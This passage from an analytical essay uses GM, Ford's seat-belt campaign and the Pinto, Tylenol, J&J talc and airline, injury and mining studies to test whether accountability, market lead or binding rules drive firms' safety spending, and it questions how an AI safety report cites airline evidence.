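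A supporter of the accountability view would say that GM had no reason to care about safety. The industry had long maintained that drivers and roads caused accidents, and the states, which were responsible for car safety, mostly accepted this, as did some judges. In 1966, a federal appeals court ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that a car maker had no duty to design a car that would protect its occupants in a collision. Under that ruling, if a driver hit a tree and the steering column went through his chest, the crash counted as the cause of the injury. Another appeals court held otherwise only in 1968, ruling in *Larsen v. General Motors* that a manufacturer could be liable for injuries that its design had made worse.

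GM behaved differently when a fault was plainly its own and no driver could be blamed. During the same safety debate, it discovered that slush could freeze the accelerator open on some of its cars and keep the driver from slowing down. Time reported that GM had received only five complaints but recalled 1.5 million cars to fit a splash plate, at a cost of $3 million. This was more than twice its research figure, though only $2 a car. But senators were watching GM closely at the time, and it might have handled the problem more quietly a few years earlier.

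In November 1965, Ralph Nader, a lawyer and unpaid adviser to Ribicoff's subcommittee, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry's designs. GM hired private detectives to follow him. Daugherty, writing for History.com, reports that the company called the investigation "routine" and said it wanted to know whether Nader represented people suing over the Corvair, one of the cars he criticised. Roche apologised to the subcommittee in March 1966, then returned to the witness chair and apologised again. According to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*, he promised that GM would not investigate its critics in future.

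The affair points to a weakness in the accountability view. A firm that expects to pay for harm can make its product safer, but it can also try to stop people from tracing the harm to it. In the inequality, the firm can try to change h as well as the probability of an accident. Hiring detectives costs much less than redesigning a car. GM's attempt backfired, turning a little-noticed book into a best-seller, but a more discreet company might have succeeded.

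Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later that year with no opposing votes in either chamber. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), the act directed the government to issue safety standards and banned the sale of new cars that failed to meet them. It also required manufacturers to tell buyers and the government about defects and explain how to deal with them, and it let inspectors enter factories and demand safety records. The first standards brought shoulder and lap belts, collapsible steering columns, dual brakes and safer door latches.

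The Act's standards therefore bound GM's rivals, including foreign ones, and its duty to report defects made harm easier to trace. The Levin Center cites an advocacy group's estimate that the new laws saved more than 3.5 million lives by 2014, but roads, emergency medicine and attitudes to drink-driving also changed a lot over those 48 years. It is clearer that GM could have paid for collapsible steering columns and better door latches long before 1966 without losing its place to a rival.

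Snell (1974), an industry critic who testified to the Senate, argued that concentration had insulated the three largest American car makers from change, and that GM's secure lead was part of the problem. He advocated breaking up the companies, so he had reason to argue this strongly, but the record on seat belts gives his argument some support.

### Ford tries to sell safety

In 1956, Ford had 28.4% of the American market and GM had 50.8%. Ford had spent several years studying how people were injured in crashes. In one comparison, it matched 81 cars with seat belts to 81 similar cars without them and found about 60% fewer injuries in the cars with belts. The sample was small, but the finding agreed with Cornell's results.

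Ford built new door latches, a deep-centred steering wheel and a safer mirror into all of its 1956 cars, and offered seat belts and padding as options, at cost. Making belts standard would have cost $37.5 million, at about $5 per belt and five belts in each of 1.5 million cars, and many buyers thought belts would trap them in a burning car. Instead, Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of the total, about $7.3 million, to promote safety.

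No law required any of this, and Ford had little to fear from the courts, which is a problem for the accountability view. Ronan offers two explanations. One is that Robert McNamara, then a Ford vice-president, seems to have cared about safety and also warned colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did nothing. The other is that Ford needed another selling point, because it had barely restyled its cars that year while GM had substantially restyled the Chevrolet.

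GM had tried hard to keep seat belts off the market. Its safety engineer chaired an industry committee that concluded in 1955 that recommending seat belts would be unethical, because nobody knew whether they did more harm than good. Some of the evidence came from experiments in which researchers used window-washers' belts to strap drugged dogs into a falling cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, which was never published. Ford, a challenger, then began advertising safety, and this competition pushed GM, the market leader, to give in and offer belts too.

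GM reportedly believed that any mention of crashes made driving seem less fun and put people off buying cars. If so, its size gave it a particular reason to keep quiet, because a firm with a larger share of the market loses more sales when customers start to worry about the product itself. Suppose a safety campaign puts off 2% of buyers in a market of 6 million cars, but wins 50,000 customers from competitors for the company that runs it. (These effects are invented, but the market shares used here are those of 1956.) If Ford ran the campaign, it would lose about 34,000 of the 120,000 discouraged buyers and gain 50,000 customers, a net gain of 16,000. GM would lose about 61,000 and gain 50,000, a net loss of 11,000.

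Ford's campaign lasted only a few months. Chevrolet pulled ahead around the end of 1955, and in January Ford's managers told the publicity department to go back to promoting performance and styling. The industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell" and repeated it for a decade.

The sales figures do not support that lesson. Ford's share of the market rose slightly in 1956, from 27.6% to 28.4%, while GM's stayed the same. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold an extra 200,000 cars. Ford also reported that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and about one in seven ordered belts, although Ronan's history also includes a count of 11.2% for belts. Only 4% had ordered power steering when Ford introduced it three years earlier. McNamara told Congress that demand for belts had far exceeded expectations and that Ford could not get enough buckles.

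Most of these figures come from Ford, which had some reason to present its campaign as a success. Even one in seven is a small share of buyers for a device that might save their lives. Ronan calculates that a ten-year delay in adopting belts caused 200,000 deaths, but this assumes that every car had belts and that everyone wore them. If only one driver in seven had worn a belt, the same calculation would give fewer than 30,000. Competition could have saved many lives, though probably far fewer than the rule that later put belts in every car.

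Nader instead attributes the retreat to pressure from GM. He writes that GM executives telephoned Ford to complain and put pressure on the former GM men who by then ran much of Ford. Ronan repeats this account but relies heavily on Nader for the details. If it is true, GM used its position to prevent competition on safety; otherwise, Ford backed down on its own.

Buyers also struggled to tell good belts from bad ones. In 1956, Consumers Union tested 39 brands and found that 26 did not meet minimum standards. The failures included belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs, both GM cars. An industry association dominated by GM had earlier helped block an attempt to write a common standard. A customer who paid for safety could therefore unknowingly buy a belt that would tear in a crash.

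### The Pinto

By the late 1960s, Ford faced new competition from small imported cars, particularly Volkswagens and Japanese models. It responded with the Pinto, which was to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The California Court of Appeal described what happened next in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). Because the court was reviewing a jury's verdict against Ford, it had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs.

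The Pinto was a rush project, and styling came before engineering. Car makers in Europe and Japan preferred to put a small car's fuel tank above the rear axle, where a collision from behind was less likely to reach it. The Pinto's styling required Ford to put the tank behind the axle. This left only 9 or 10 inches to absorb an impact, and exposed bolts in front of the tank could puncture it. Ford knew about the alternative. According to FindLaw, Ford had been assigned a 1961 patent on a tank above and in front of the axle, and had used that design in a car of the late 1950s. The imports that threatened Ford therefore generally had the safer layout, so Ford did not have to choose the more dangerous one to match them.

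In Ford's tests, the Pinto's fuel tank leaked when the car was hit from behind at 21 miles per hour. The Court of Appeal listed several possible fixes. The fleet-wide costs below assume 1.4 million cars, the number Ford eventually recalled.

| Change | Cost per car | Cost for 1.4 million cars | Rear impact the car would withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield between the axle housing and the tank | $2.35 | $3.3m | Not stated separately |
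| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8 | $7.4m to $11.2m | About 21 mph, in tests with a rubber bladder |
| Tank above the axle, with a protective barrier | $9.95 | $13.9m | 50 mph or more |
| Stronger rear, smooth axle, better bumper and more crush space | $15.30 | $21.4m | 34 to 38 mph |

The safest change, moving the fuel tank, cost less in parts than strengthening everything around it, but Ford would have had to give up the styling. A former Ford engineer who had run crash testing told the jury that senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save money.

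Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, reject this picture of a few executives choosing to sell a deadly car. They argue, from original documents and interviews, that nobody made such a decision, and that the Pinto came out of the ordinary routines of separate departments, in an industry and under laws that treated its weaknesses as normal. Their account is closer to the engineer's than it seems, because a department that routinely refuses any change that adds cost would refuse this one without an executive deciding to.

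The best-known evidence against Ford is a memo comparing the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the memo famous, reporting that Ford had waited eight years to fix the car because, by its cost-benefit analysis, acting sooner would not be profitable. Most people who have heard of the Pinto remember some version of this story, in which Ford calculated that paying off the victims would be cheaper than fixing the tank.

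The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the story about the Ford memo in a 1991 law review article, which WardsAuto summarises. Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. It dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers and covered all American cars and light trucks, not just Pintos. It did not include the cost of lawsuits.

In its calculation, Ford assumed that an $11 part in each of 12.5 million vehicles would prevent 180 deaths from burns, 180 serious injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued a death at $200,000 (the regulator's figure), an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700. The benefits came to $49.5 million and the cost to $137.5 million. If Ford had valued a death at about $690,000, the benefits would have equaled the cost.

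In terms of the inequality, the memo compares the cost of a precaution with the harm to everyone. Because it leaves out the share of that harm Ford would bear, it cannot show that low liability made Ford careless, though it does show Ford using a low price for human life to resist a rule.

Schwartz also thought the death toll had been exaggerated. Mother Jones estimated at least 500 deaths from Pinto fires, while federal investigators had counted 27 from rear-end fires by the time of the recall. At $200,000 per death, preventing all 27 would have been worth $5.4 million, much less than the $21.4 million cost of thoroughly strengthening the car. By the standards of the time, that repair might not have been justified. But the $2.35 shield would have been worth its cost if it had prevented 17 of the 27 deaths, even without counting people who survived with terrible burns.

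Ford did not fit the shield until it had to. It changed the Pinto to meet a federal standard for rear impacts that took effect with the 1977 models, but left the older cars as they were. In February 1978, a California jury awarded $128 million to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned at 13, and to the family of the driver, who had died. In May, federal regulators made an initial finding that the fuel system was defective and scheduled a public hearing for 14 June. Ford announced a recall a few days before the hearing. Ford's *Pinto Recall Report* (1978) put the number of cars, including the similar Mercury Bobcat, at about 1.4 million.

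The case cost Ford less than the jury's award suggests, and the courts took years to resolve it. The trial judge cut the punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million, which brought the total to about $6.6 million. Ford would have had to lose more than three such cases before the judgments exceeded the cost of strengthening every recalled car. The accident happened in 1972, the verdict came almost six years later and the appeal ended in 1981. A manager deciding where to put a fuel tank in 1969 would probably not have worried about any of this.

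### The leader and the challenger

GM and Ford had very different market positions, but in the long run neither spent much on safety until the law changed. GM could afford to but didn't need to. Ford spent money on safety for a while in 1956, when it helped the company compete, and stopped when it no longer seemed to help. Ford later left a cheap precaution out of the Pinto, a car it needed quickly. This is the best evidence the industry's history offers that market position matters less than people on either side of the AI debate assume.

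The pattern has exceptions, and a rule did not make GM a careful company either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fix car design before lawsuit* describes a case over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu whose fuel tank ruptured when another car hit it from behind. GM built that car after the federal rear-impact standard took effect. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $1.09 billion. FindLaw's *Gas Tank Fires* reports that the government first proposed a fuel-leak standard, for frontal crashes, in 1966, so car makers had a long time to consider fuel tank safety. The leader and the challenger both ended up in court over much the same defect, GM about 20 years after it sold the car.

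### Tylenol in 1982

Johnson & Johnson's Tylenol was the leading non-prescription painkiller in the United States, with about 35% of the market and sales of around $400 million a year. At the end of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had filled with cyanide. Investigators concluded that the poisoner had tampered with bottles after they left the factory. Nobody has been convicted of the murders.

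Within a week, Johnson & Johnson recalled every bottle of Tylenol capsules in the country, about 31 million. The recall cost the company roughly $100 million. Tylenol's share of the market fell to about 7% or 8%. In November, Johnson & Johnson brought the capsules back in a glued box, with a plastic seal around the cap and a foil seal across the mouth of the bottle. A year after the poisonings, Tylenol had about 30% of the market again.

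Business schools still teach the recall as an example of ethical leadership, and it was also a good investment. Tylenol had $400 million in annual sales and 35% of the market, so each percentage point was worth about $11 million a year. Its share recovered from 7% to 30%, which restored about $260 million in annual sales. The recall cost less than five months of those recovered sales. Some customers would have returned without a recall, and sales are not the same as profit. But Tylenol brought in 15% to 20% of the company's profit, so managers had a strong financial reason to save it.

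Johnson & Johnson was also under heavy pressure. The deaths were national news within hours, and the product's name was widely known. By the time of the recall, the mayor of Chicago had ordered shops to remove Tylenol and many shops elsewhere had removed it voluntarily, so much of the recalled stock was already worth very little. However, federal officials reportedly advised the company against a nationwide recall of the capsules because it might encourage imitators, and the company recalled them anyway.

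Lawsuits probably mattered less to Johnson & Johnson than lost sales. The poisoner was a stranger, so the company could plausibly deny responsibility, though the victims' families argued that it should have sealed its bottles. It settled with them in 1991. Customers, however, could switch to aspirin immediately.

A strict critic would add that Johnson & Johnson did not choose the safest option in 1982. Solid tablets are much harder to poison than capsules, which anyone can pull apart, but many customers preferred capsules and the company kept selling them. In February 1986, a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from one of the new sealed packages, and the company then stopped selling non-prescription capsules. The FDA had also required tamper-resistant packaging for all such medicines, so competitors had to pay for it too.

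### Talc, and harm that takes decades

Johnson & Johnson handled its baby powder very differently. Tens of thousands of people have sued the company, claiming that the talc in the powder gave them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in the lining of the lungs and other organs. They allege that the talc sometimes contained asbestos, and that the company knew this for decades and hid it. Johnson & Johnson denies both claims and says its talc was safe.

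In December 2018, Reuters reported that Johnson & Johnson's own tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had sometimes found small amounts of asbestos in its talc, and that the company had not told regulators about those results. Johnson & Johnson rejected the report as misleading. Earlier that year, a Missouri jury had found the company liable to 22 women with ovarian cancer and awarded them $4.69 billion. An appeals court reduced the award to $2.12 billion but upheld liability for most of the women, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021. Other juries have sided with the company.

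A verdict decides what happened to particular people, and the broader science on talc and cancer is less settled. In 2024, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified talc as probably carcinogenic to humans. But a 2020 study that pooled data on more than 250,000 American women found no statistically significant link between powder use and ovarian cancer. Johnson & Johnson may have believed that its powder was harmless.

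Johnson & Johnson had sold a cornstarch version of its baby powder since about 1980, so it could easily have dropped talc at any time without giving up the brand. It stopped selling the talc version in the United States and Canada in 2020, and worldwide in 2023. It attributed the 2020 decision to a fall in demand, caused partly by what it called misinformation.

It also tried to limit what it would have to pay. In 2021, it moved its talc liabilities into a new subsidiary, which promptly filed for bankruptcy, although the parent company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts threw out two of these attempts. In March 2025, a judge in Texas rejected a third, which would have settled most of the claims for $8 billion or more, and the claims went back to the ordinary courts. Like GM with its detectives, the company was trying to reduce its share of the cost of harm from products it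 had already sold.

Cancer can take decades to develop, and a woman who used several cosmetics cannot easily show which one, if any, caused it. When a customer collapses minutes after swallowing a capsule, the bottle is still there as evidence. On the accountability view, this difference explains why Johnson & Johnson spent $100 million in a week on the Tylenol capsules but waited about 40 years to drop talc.

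### Whether accountability made the difference

A fair objection is that these cases differ in much besides accountability. The Tylenol poisonings were an outsider's crime, so the company could recall the capsules without admitting fault. A firm that recalls its own faulty product gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it. Tylenol was also cheap to replace and easy to seal, while a car takes years to redesign. James Burke, the chairman in 1982, had revived the company's written credo, which put customers before shareholders. The people who dealt with talc over the decades may have taken it less seriously.

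Comparing cases within one company avoids some of these objections. GM recalled 1.5 million cars over an accelerator fault while spending very little on research into what happened to people in crashes. Its market share was the same in both cases, so the security of its lead cannot explain the difference. Johnson & Johnson's position was also broadly the same in its two cases, since it was a rich company with strong brands in both painkillers and talc. Each company acted quickly in the case where the harm could be traced directly to its product. But these are only two comparisons, and cost and honest doubt could explain part of the contrast, because the accelerator repair was cheap and the evidence on talc was disputed.

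A better test would be a change in liability while everything else stayed the same. The *Larsen* decision of 1968 might have provided one, since it made car makers liable for crash injuries they had previously been able to ignore, but the first federal safety standards arrived at almost the same time. A researcher could still compare hazards that the new standards covered with hazards subject only to lawsuits. If car makers reduced both at the same rate, liability was probably a major reason. If they reduced only the hazards that the standards covered, the binding-rules view would look stronger.

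Vaccines offer a similar test for the drug industry. In 1986, Congress moved most claims for injuries from childhood vaccines out of the ordinary courts and into a compensation fund financed by a tax on each dose. The manufacturers still had to satisfy the FDA. If they then became noticeably less careful, that would suggest that fear of lawsuits had been keeping them careful. If they did not, FDA approval was probably enough without the threat of lawsuits, and the drug industry would be much stronger evidence for binding rules than for liability.

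## What statistical studies find on profit, competition and safety

The companies in the last three sections are well known because of dramatic events: the deaths in the Pinto and the 737 MAX, and Johnson & Johnson's recall of Tylenol. A firm attracts no investigators if it cuts its testing and has no accident, or if it quietly pays for a precaution that works.

Studying only the famous cases can make a harmless practice look dangerous. Suppose 80 of the 100 firms in an industry are rushing to keep up with a rival, and every firm has a 5% chance of a disaster whether it rushes or not. On average, five firms will have a disaster, and four of those will have been rushing. Someone who studied only the disasters might well wrongly blame the rush. To avoid the mistake, they would have to know that most of the firms without a disaster were rushing too.

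Fatal accidents are also rare enough that a manager who cut corners would usually see nothing happen. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large American airlines, which averaged one fatal accident per airline about every six years. If an average airline in that group doubled its risk, its chance of getting through the next year without a fatal accident would fall from about 85% to about 72%.

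Statistical studies reduce these problems by including firms whether or not they had a disaster. They are most useful for testing whether firms with more money or less competition run safer operations. They should if the secure-lead view is right, but on the accountability view, spare money should make little difference unless the firm also bears the harm. Profit is only a rough measure of a secure lead, though, because a profitable firm may be about to lose its market and a monopolist may be deep in debt.

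### Airline profits and accidents

Rose's data cover 1957 to 1986. She measured profitability by operating margin, the share of an airline's revenue left after its running costs but before interest and tax. She tested whether an airline's margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next. Using the earlier year's margin matters because crashes cost airlines money, so accidents and low profits could occur in the same year even if low profits didn't cause the accidents.

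An accident here means an event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. Rose assumed that the number of accidents depends on how many flights an airline makes and on a rate per flight, which can change with its margin and other conditions:

expected accidents = flights × exp(b × margin + other factors)

The other factors include the airline's average flight length, its experience, the share of its flights that were international, and whether it operated in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. The model also accounts for anything that changed safety for every airline in a given year, such as better air traffic control.

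The estimate of b was about −0.97, so more profitable airlines had fewer accidents. When an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, a typical variation in the data, its expected accident rate fell by about 7%. At the average rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights, or one fewer accident in every four million flights. The result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If profit had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

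Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years to test whether good management explained both higher profits and fewer accidents. The link between profit and accidents became stronger and more precisely estimated, which is good evidence that the quality of management does not explain it. A bad year could still bring other problems that the study did not measure, such as the loss of experienced staff.

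The result is much less clear for the largest airlines, which matter most to a question about market leaders. Rose divided the airlines into three groups by their number of flights. When each airline is compared with itself, the estimates imply that a five-point rise in the margin cuts accidents by about 13% at the smallest airlines, 9% at medium-sized ones and 3% at the largest. By the usual statistical standard, the true effect at the largest airlines could be anything from 9% fewer accidents to 2% more, so we cannot conclude whether profit affected their safety.

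Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards such as near collisions that end without serious harm. There are 87 incidents per million flights, compared with 3 accidents, so a few years of incident data can be more informative. In records from 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, roughly 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones, and about 1% more at large ones.

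That last result may reflect more thorough reporting by profitable large airlines rather than carelessness. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so if rich airlines do this more conscientiously, they will look more dangerous than they are. The same bias would make struggling small airlines look safer than they are, so it cannot explain why they reported more incidents.

Rose offers several reasons why the largest airlines might differ. They can borrow more easily in a bad year, the public knows more about their safety, and the FAA may inspect them more closely. If the inspections are the reason, the largest airlines kept up their spending in bad years because they had to, and the finding is stronger evidence that binding rules protect safety than that a secure market lead does.

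Even the clearer result for small airlines has two possible explanations, which Rose's data could not separate. An airline may cut maintenance because it has run out of money, as the secure-lead view suggests. But an airline close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from a crash, so low profits can reduce h as well as the money available for safety.

A later study suggests that lower profit does not always mean less safety. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. For every 10% by which profits missed or beat the target, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. An airline that aimed to earn $100 million would then have been safer in a year when it earned $80 million than in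 one when it earned $100 million.

A manager who is slightly short of a target has a reason to postpone small expenses, while one who has missed it badly gains nothing by doing so. Madsen does not think managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target, however. His result conflicts with Rose's for airlines having a bad year. This may be partly because Rose's model allowed accidents only to rise or fall steadily with profit, so it could not have detected a peak in the middle. The two also studied different airlines and periods. If Madsen is right, a firm's total wealth matters less than whether a small saving would make the difference between success and failure, much as Dafoe suggests about races between close rivals.

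### Injuries at work when money is short

Workplace injuries are far more common than plane crashes, which makes them easier to study. Carrier Management (2016), an insurance trade publication, reports more than 3.5 million work-related injuries and illnesses a year in the United States, at an estimated cost of $250 billion.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested whether firms have more injuries when they are short of money. Using records from an annual government survey of injuries, they found that injury rates rise when a firm has more debt or suddenly loses income, and fall when it receives unexpected money. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), describes how they compared the same workplaces over time, rather than comparing a sawmill with an office. Changes in income had the largest effect on injury rates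 at firms that were already heavily in debt.

Cohn and Wardlaw's study is some of the best evidence that firms use spare money to pay for safety. They looked for gains and losses of income that the firms had not caused, which makes it less likely that bad management produced both the losses and the injuries. They also found that firms with more injuries are worth substantially less. If the injuries caused the lower value, these firms hurt themselves by cutting safety, and probably did so because they lacked the money rather than because they did not care.

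But even a firm that cares only about profit has reasons to protect its employees that it may not have to protect strangers. When workers get hurt, the firm may have to compensate them, replace them while they recover and pay more to attract new ones. Cohn and Wardlaw's results therefore suggest that extra money helps a firm buy precautions it already has a reason to want. DuPont in the early 1980s had plenty of money but little reason to want a substitute for CFCs, and it stopped looking for one.

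Lenders can also put a firm under pressure. Loans often come with conditions, called covenants, such as keeping total debt below four times annual earnings. If the firm breaks one, the lender gains power over how the firm is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety then gets worse for ordinary employees, and attributes this to pressure from creditors to cut costs. A firm that breaks a covenant is often in trouble already, which may have caused some of the extra injuries.

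A firm can therefore have a secure lead and still have little money to spare. A water company with no rivals but very large debts might delay repairs because its bank insists on savings. In secure-lead arguments, the main threat to safety spending usually comes from other firms, but the covenant study suggests that protecting a leader from competition would not help much if its investors demanded the same cuts.

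Evidence from mining fits the secure-lead view less well. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how safety at American metal mines changed with world metal prices. A single mine has almost no influence on the world price of copper, so changes in the price are close to a natural experiment. When prices rose, injuries increased substantially and mines broke more safety rules, whereas mines should have become safer if money were all that mattered.

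The likely reason is that a high price makes each day of lost production more expensive. Suppose a mine produces $100,000 of copper a day and must stop for a day to repair tunnel supports. If the price of copper doubles, the same stop costs $200,000 in sales. The mine can afford the repair more easily than before, but it has a stronger reason to postpone it. In the inequality, the boom raises C, the direct cost of safety.

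Charles and colleagues also examined changes that gave mines more cash without raising the value of their output, and found that these reduced injuries. For example, when the price of gold rises, a company that owns both a gold mine and a copper mine may have more to spend on safety at the copper mine, while an hour of copper production is worth no more than before. Extra cash can thus improve safety while a profitable boom worsens it, and in the mines the boom usually had the larger effect.

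A race between rivals does not explain the rise in injuries either. A copper mine that stops for a day loses that day's sales but not its place in the market, because it and its rivals can all sell everything they produce at the world price. Firms can evidently sacrifice safety for speed because the product is valuable now, even if no rival threatens to overtake them. A leader with a secure position in a booming market would face the same temptation.

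### When American airlines began to compete on price

Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, suppressed price competition between American airlines, and they competed mainly on service. Deregulation let them compete on fares, while the FAA, a separate agency, remained responsible for safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviews the research on how safety changed afterward. Deregulation is a useful case to study because it put competitive pressure on the whole industry, including little-known airlines.

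A passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million between 1971 and 1978 to 1 in 7.4 million between 1979 and 1986. Safety had already been improving for decades, so later accident rates need to be compared with the earlier trend. Rose extended the trend from 1955 to 1977 into the following years and found that it predicted the accident rate closely. Accidents were slightly above the trend from 1987 to 1990, but four years were too few to show whether that was more than chance.

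The share of airline accidents caused by equipment failure also fell after deregulation. It should have risen if airlines had been saving on maintenance, as critics feared. Oster and Zorn, two economists whose work Rose reviews, found that accidents per flight fell by 54%, while those caused by equipment failure fell by 71%. Another researcher, Kennet, studied the histories of 42 jet engines and found that airlines left more time between maintenance visits after 1978. The engines were no more likely to shut down, so at least some of the earlier maintenance had probably been unnecessary.

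These findings are compatible with the link between profit and accidents, even though competition was expected to reduce profits, because the predicted effect is small. Rose estimated from her earlier data that a fall of five percentage points in an airline's margin raises its accident rate by about 5%. If deregulation had reduced every airline's margin by that much, a rate of 3 accidents per million flights would have risen to about 3.15. Better technology cut accidents by far more over the same period, so such an increase could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. The record after deregulation therefore rules out a collapse in safety but not a modest decline.

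Most researchers who counted all accidents found no significant difference between established airlines and those that entered the market after 1978. On the secure-lead view, the new airlines should have been more dangerous, because they had no position to protect and needed to grow quickly. Their passengers did face a much higher risk of death from 1979 to 1986, at 1 in 870,000 per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But this reflects only three fatal accidents, each at a different one of the 19 new airlines. In one study, Evans estimated that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents per flight as established ones in similar conditions, possibly because regulators watched them more closely.

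Small commuter airlines offer a test of binding rules. In the late 1970s, the FAA required them to have better-qualified pilots, more training, stricter maintenance and a minimum list of working equipment. Passenger deaths per million journeys fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because fewer accidents were caused by equipment failure, pilot error or bad weather. Rose calls the effect dramatic, which may overstate what the comparison can show, because accidents on the larger jet airlines also fell by about half at around the same time without these new rules. Deaths fell most for the causes the rules addressed, which is better evidence that the rules helped, though jets improved in some of the same ways.

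From 1970 to 1980, one group of commuter airlines already had about the same overall safety record as the jet airlines. These commuter airlines flew as part of the network of Allegheny, a larger airline that became USAir. Rose doubts that better routes and aircraft fully explain their record. A crash by one of these small partners could have damaged Allegheny's reputation, so Allegheny had a reason to supervise them, which would fit the accountability view.

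Competition may also have saved lives outside the industry, a benefit that airlines' safety spending does not measure. Lower fares led some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is much more dangerous. Two researchers estimated that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thinks that figure is implausibly high, but she calculates that even a fifth of the effect would have saved more than 300 people a year, which is more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

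### What an airline loses when it crashes

The accountability view depends on how much a careless firm expects to pay. Crashes are among the most visible accidents a company can have, so if markets punish carelessness anywhere, they should do so after a crash.

Crashes cost airlines less than one might expect. Rose reviews a study by Borenstein and Zimmerman of 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5% over the next two trading days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Mitchell and Maloney studied 34 crashes that involved pilot error and found an average loss of $22 million to $31 million, of which about $10 million came from higher insurance premiums over the following five years.

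Insurance is the main reason the losses are so small. Airlines typically insure both their aircraft and their liability to victims almost completely, so insurers pay most of the immediate cost. If a hypothetical crash did $200 million of harm and cost shareholders $30 million, the airline's h would be only 0.15. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to check how carefully an airline operates, but the higher premiums they charge after a crash recover only part of what they pay.

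Passengers also return to airlines quickly after a crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman found virtually no fall in demand after crashes that happened before deregulation. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months. This result is at best marginally statistically significant, but the implied loss of revenue averaged more than $100 million. If the difference between the two periods is real, competition may have made airlines more accountable, because passengers could switch airlines more easily.

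After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, killing 273 people, shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10% in four days, and by another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the shares moved roughly in line with the market. About a third of passengers avoided the aircraft in the first two weeks after that crash, but bookings were within 10% of their earlier level by the eighth week. The difference between the two share price reactions suggests that investors in 1979 may have feared the regulator's response more than the loss of passengers.

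These estimates probably exaggerate the usual penalty for poor safety, because the studies include only fatal accidents, most of which receive heavy publicity. An airline that skips inspections and has a few minor failures may lose nothing. Statistical work on dozens of crashes therefore has the same selection problem as famous case studies.

The weak punishment may help explain why airlines seldom advertise their safety. In a chapter on airline economics, Savage writes that safety is arguably the most important quality of a flight, but that airlines rarely compete on it openly. In theory, some airlines should sell extra safety at a higher price and others should sell less of it for less. The main airlines instead offer nearly the same level, which he blames on market failures. One likely failure is that passengers cannot see how well an airline maintains its engines.

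### A claim about airlines in the AI debate

In the discussion of AI, the evidence from airline research has been overstated. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) argues that markets discourage spending on safety when a product costs a lot to develop, costs little to supply to each extra customer, and becomes more valuable as more people use it. As an example, it states that airlines in "the early commercial aviation industry" had thin profit margins and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep their fares competitive.

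The source for this example is the published version of Rose's *Fear of Flying?*. In her working paper, "cut corners" appears in an argument made by people who wanted fares regulated again, and Rose treats it as a claim to test. Her accident figures begin in 1955, long after the industry's early years. Regulation suppressed fare competition, the supposed cause of the problem, until 1978, and the accident rate kept falling after that competition arrived.

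Rose found that lower profits went with more accidents at smaller airlines. This supports the narrower claim that financial pressure can reduce safety at firms with few reserves. It does not show that competition makes a whole industry more dangerous, or that leading firms behave in the same way.

Bengio also cites four works for the general claim that firms in such markets spend too little on safety. Their titles refer to labour standards, pollution standards, the economics of online platforms and the sharing of intellectual property. The first two are about whether countries weaken their rules to compete for trade, a related but different problem from whether a company tests its product. Bengio acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in AI are lacking and that damage to a company's reputation could encourage it to be careful.

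The passage on competition in the 2026 edition is more cautious and does not use the airline example. Bengio and colleagues write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", which is the incentive the race models describe. How often airlines give in to that incentive depends on their size, their finances and who inspects them.

### The studies compared

None of these studies was designed to test the three views, so the last column of the table is a judgement. The harm they measure falls mostly on passengers and employees, who have some dealings with the firm, and hardly at all on strangers. Studies that use profit or cash to measure pressure are also better evidence about slack than about a firm's lead over its rivals.

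| Study | Measure of pressure | What happened to safety | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
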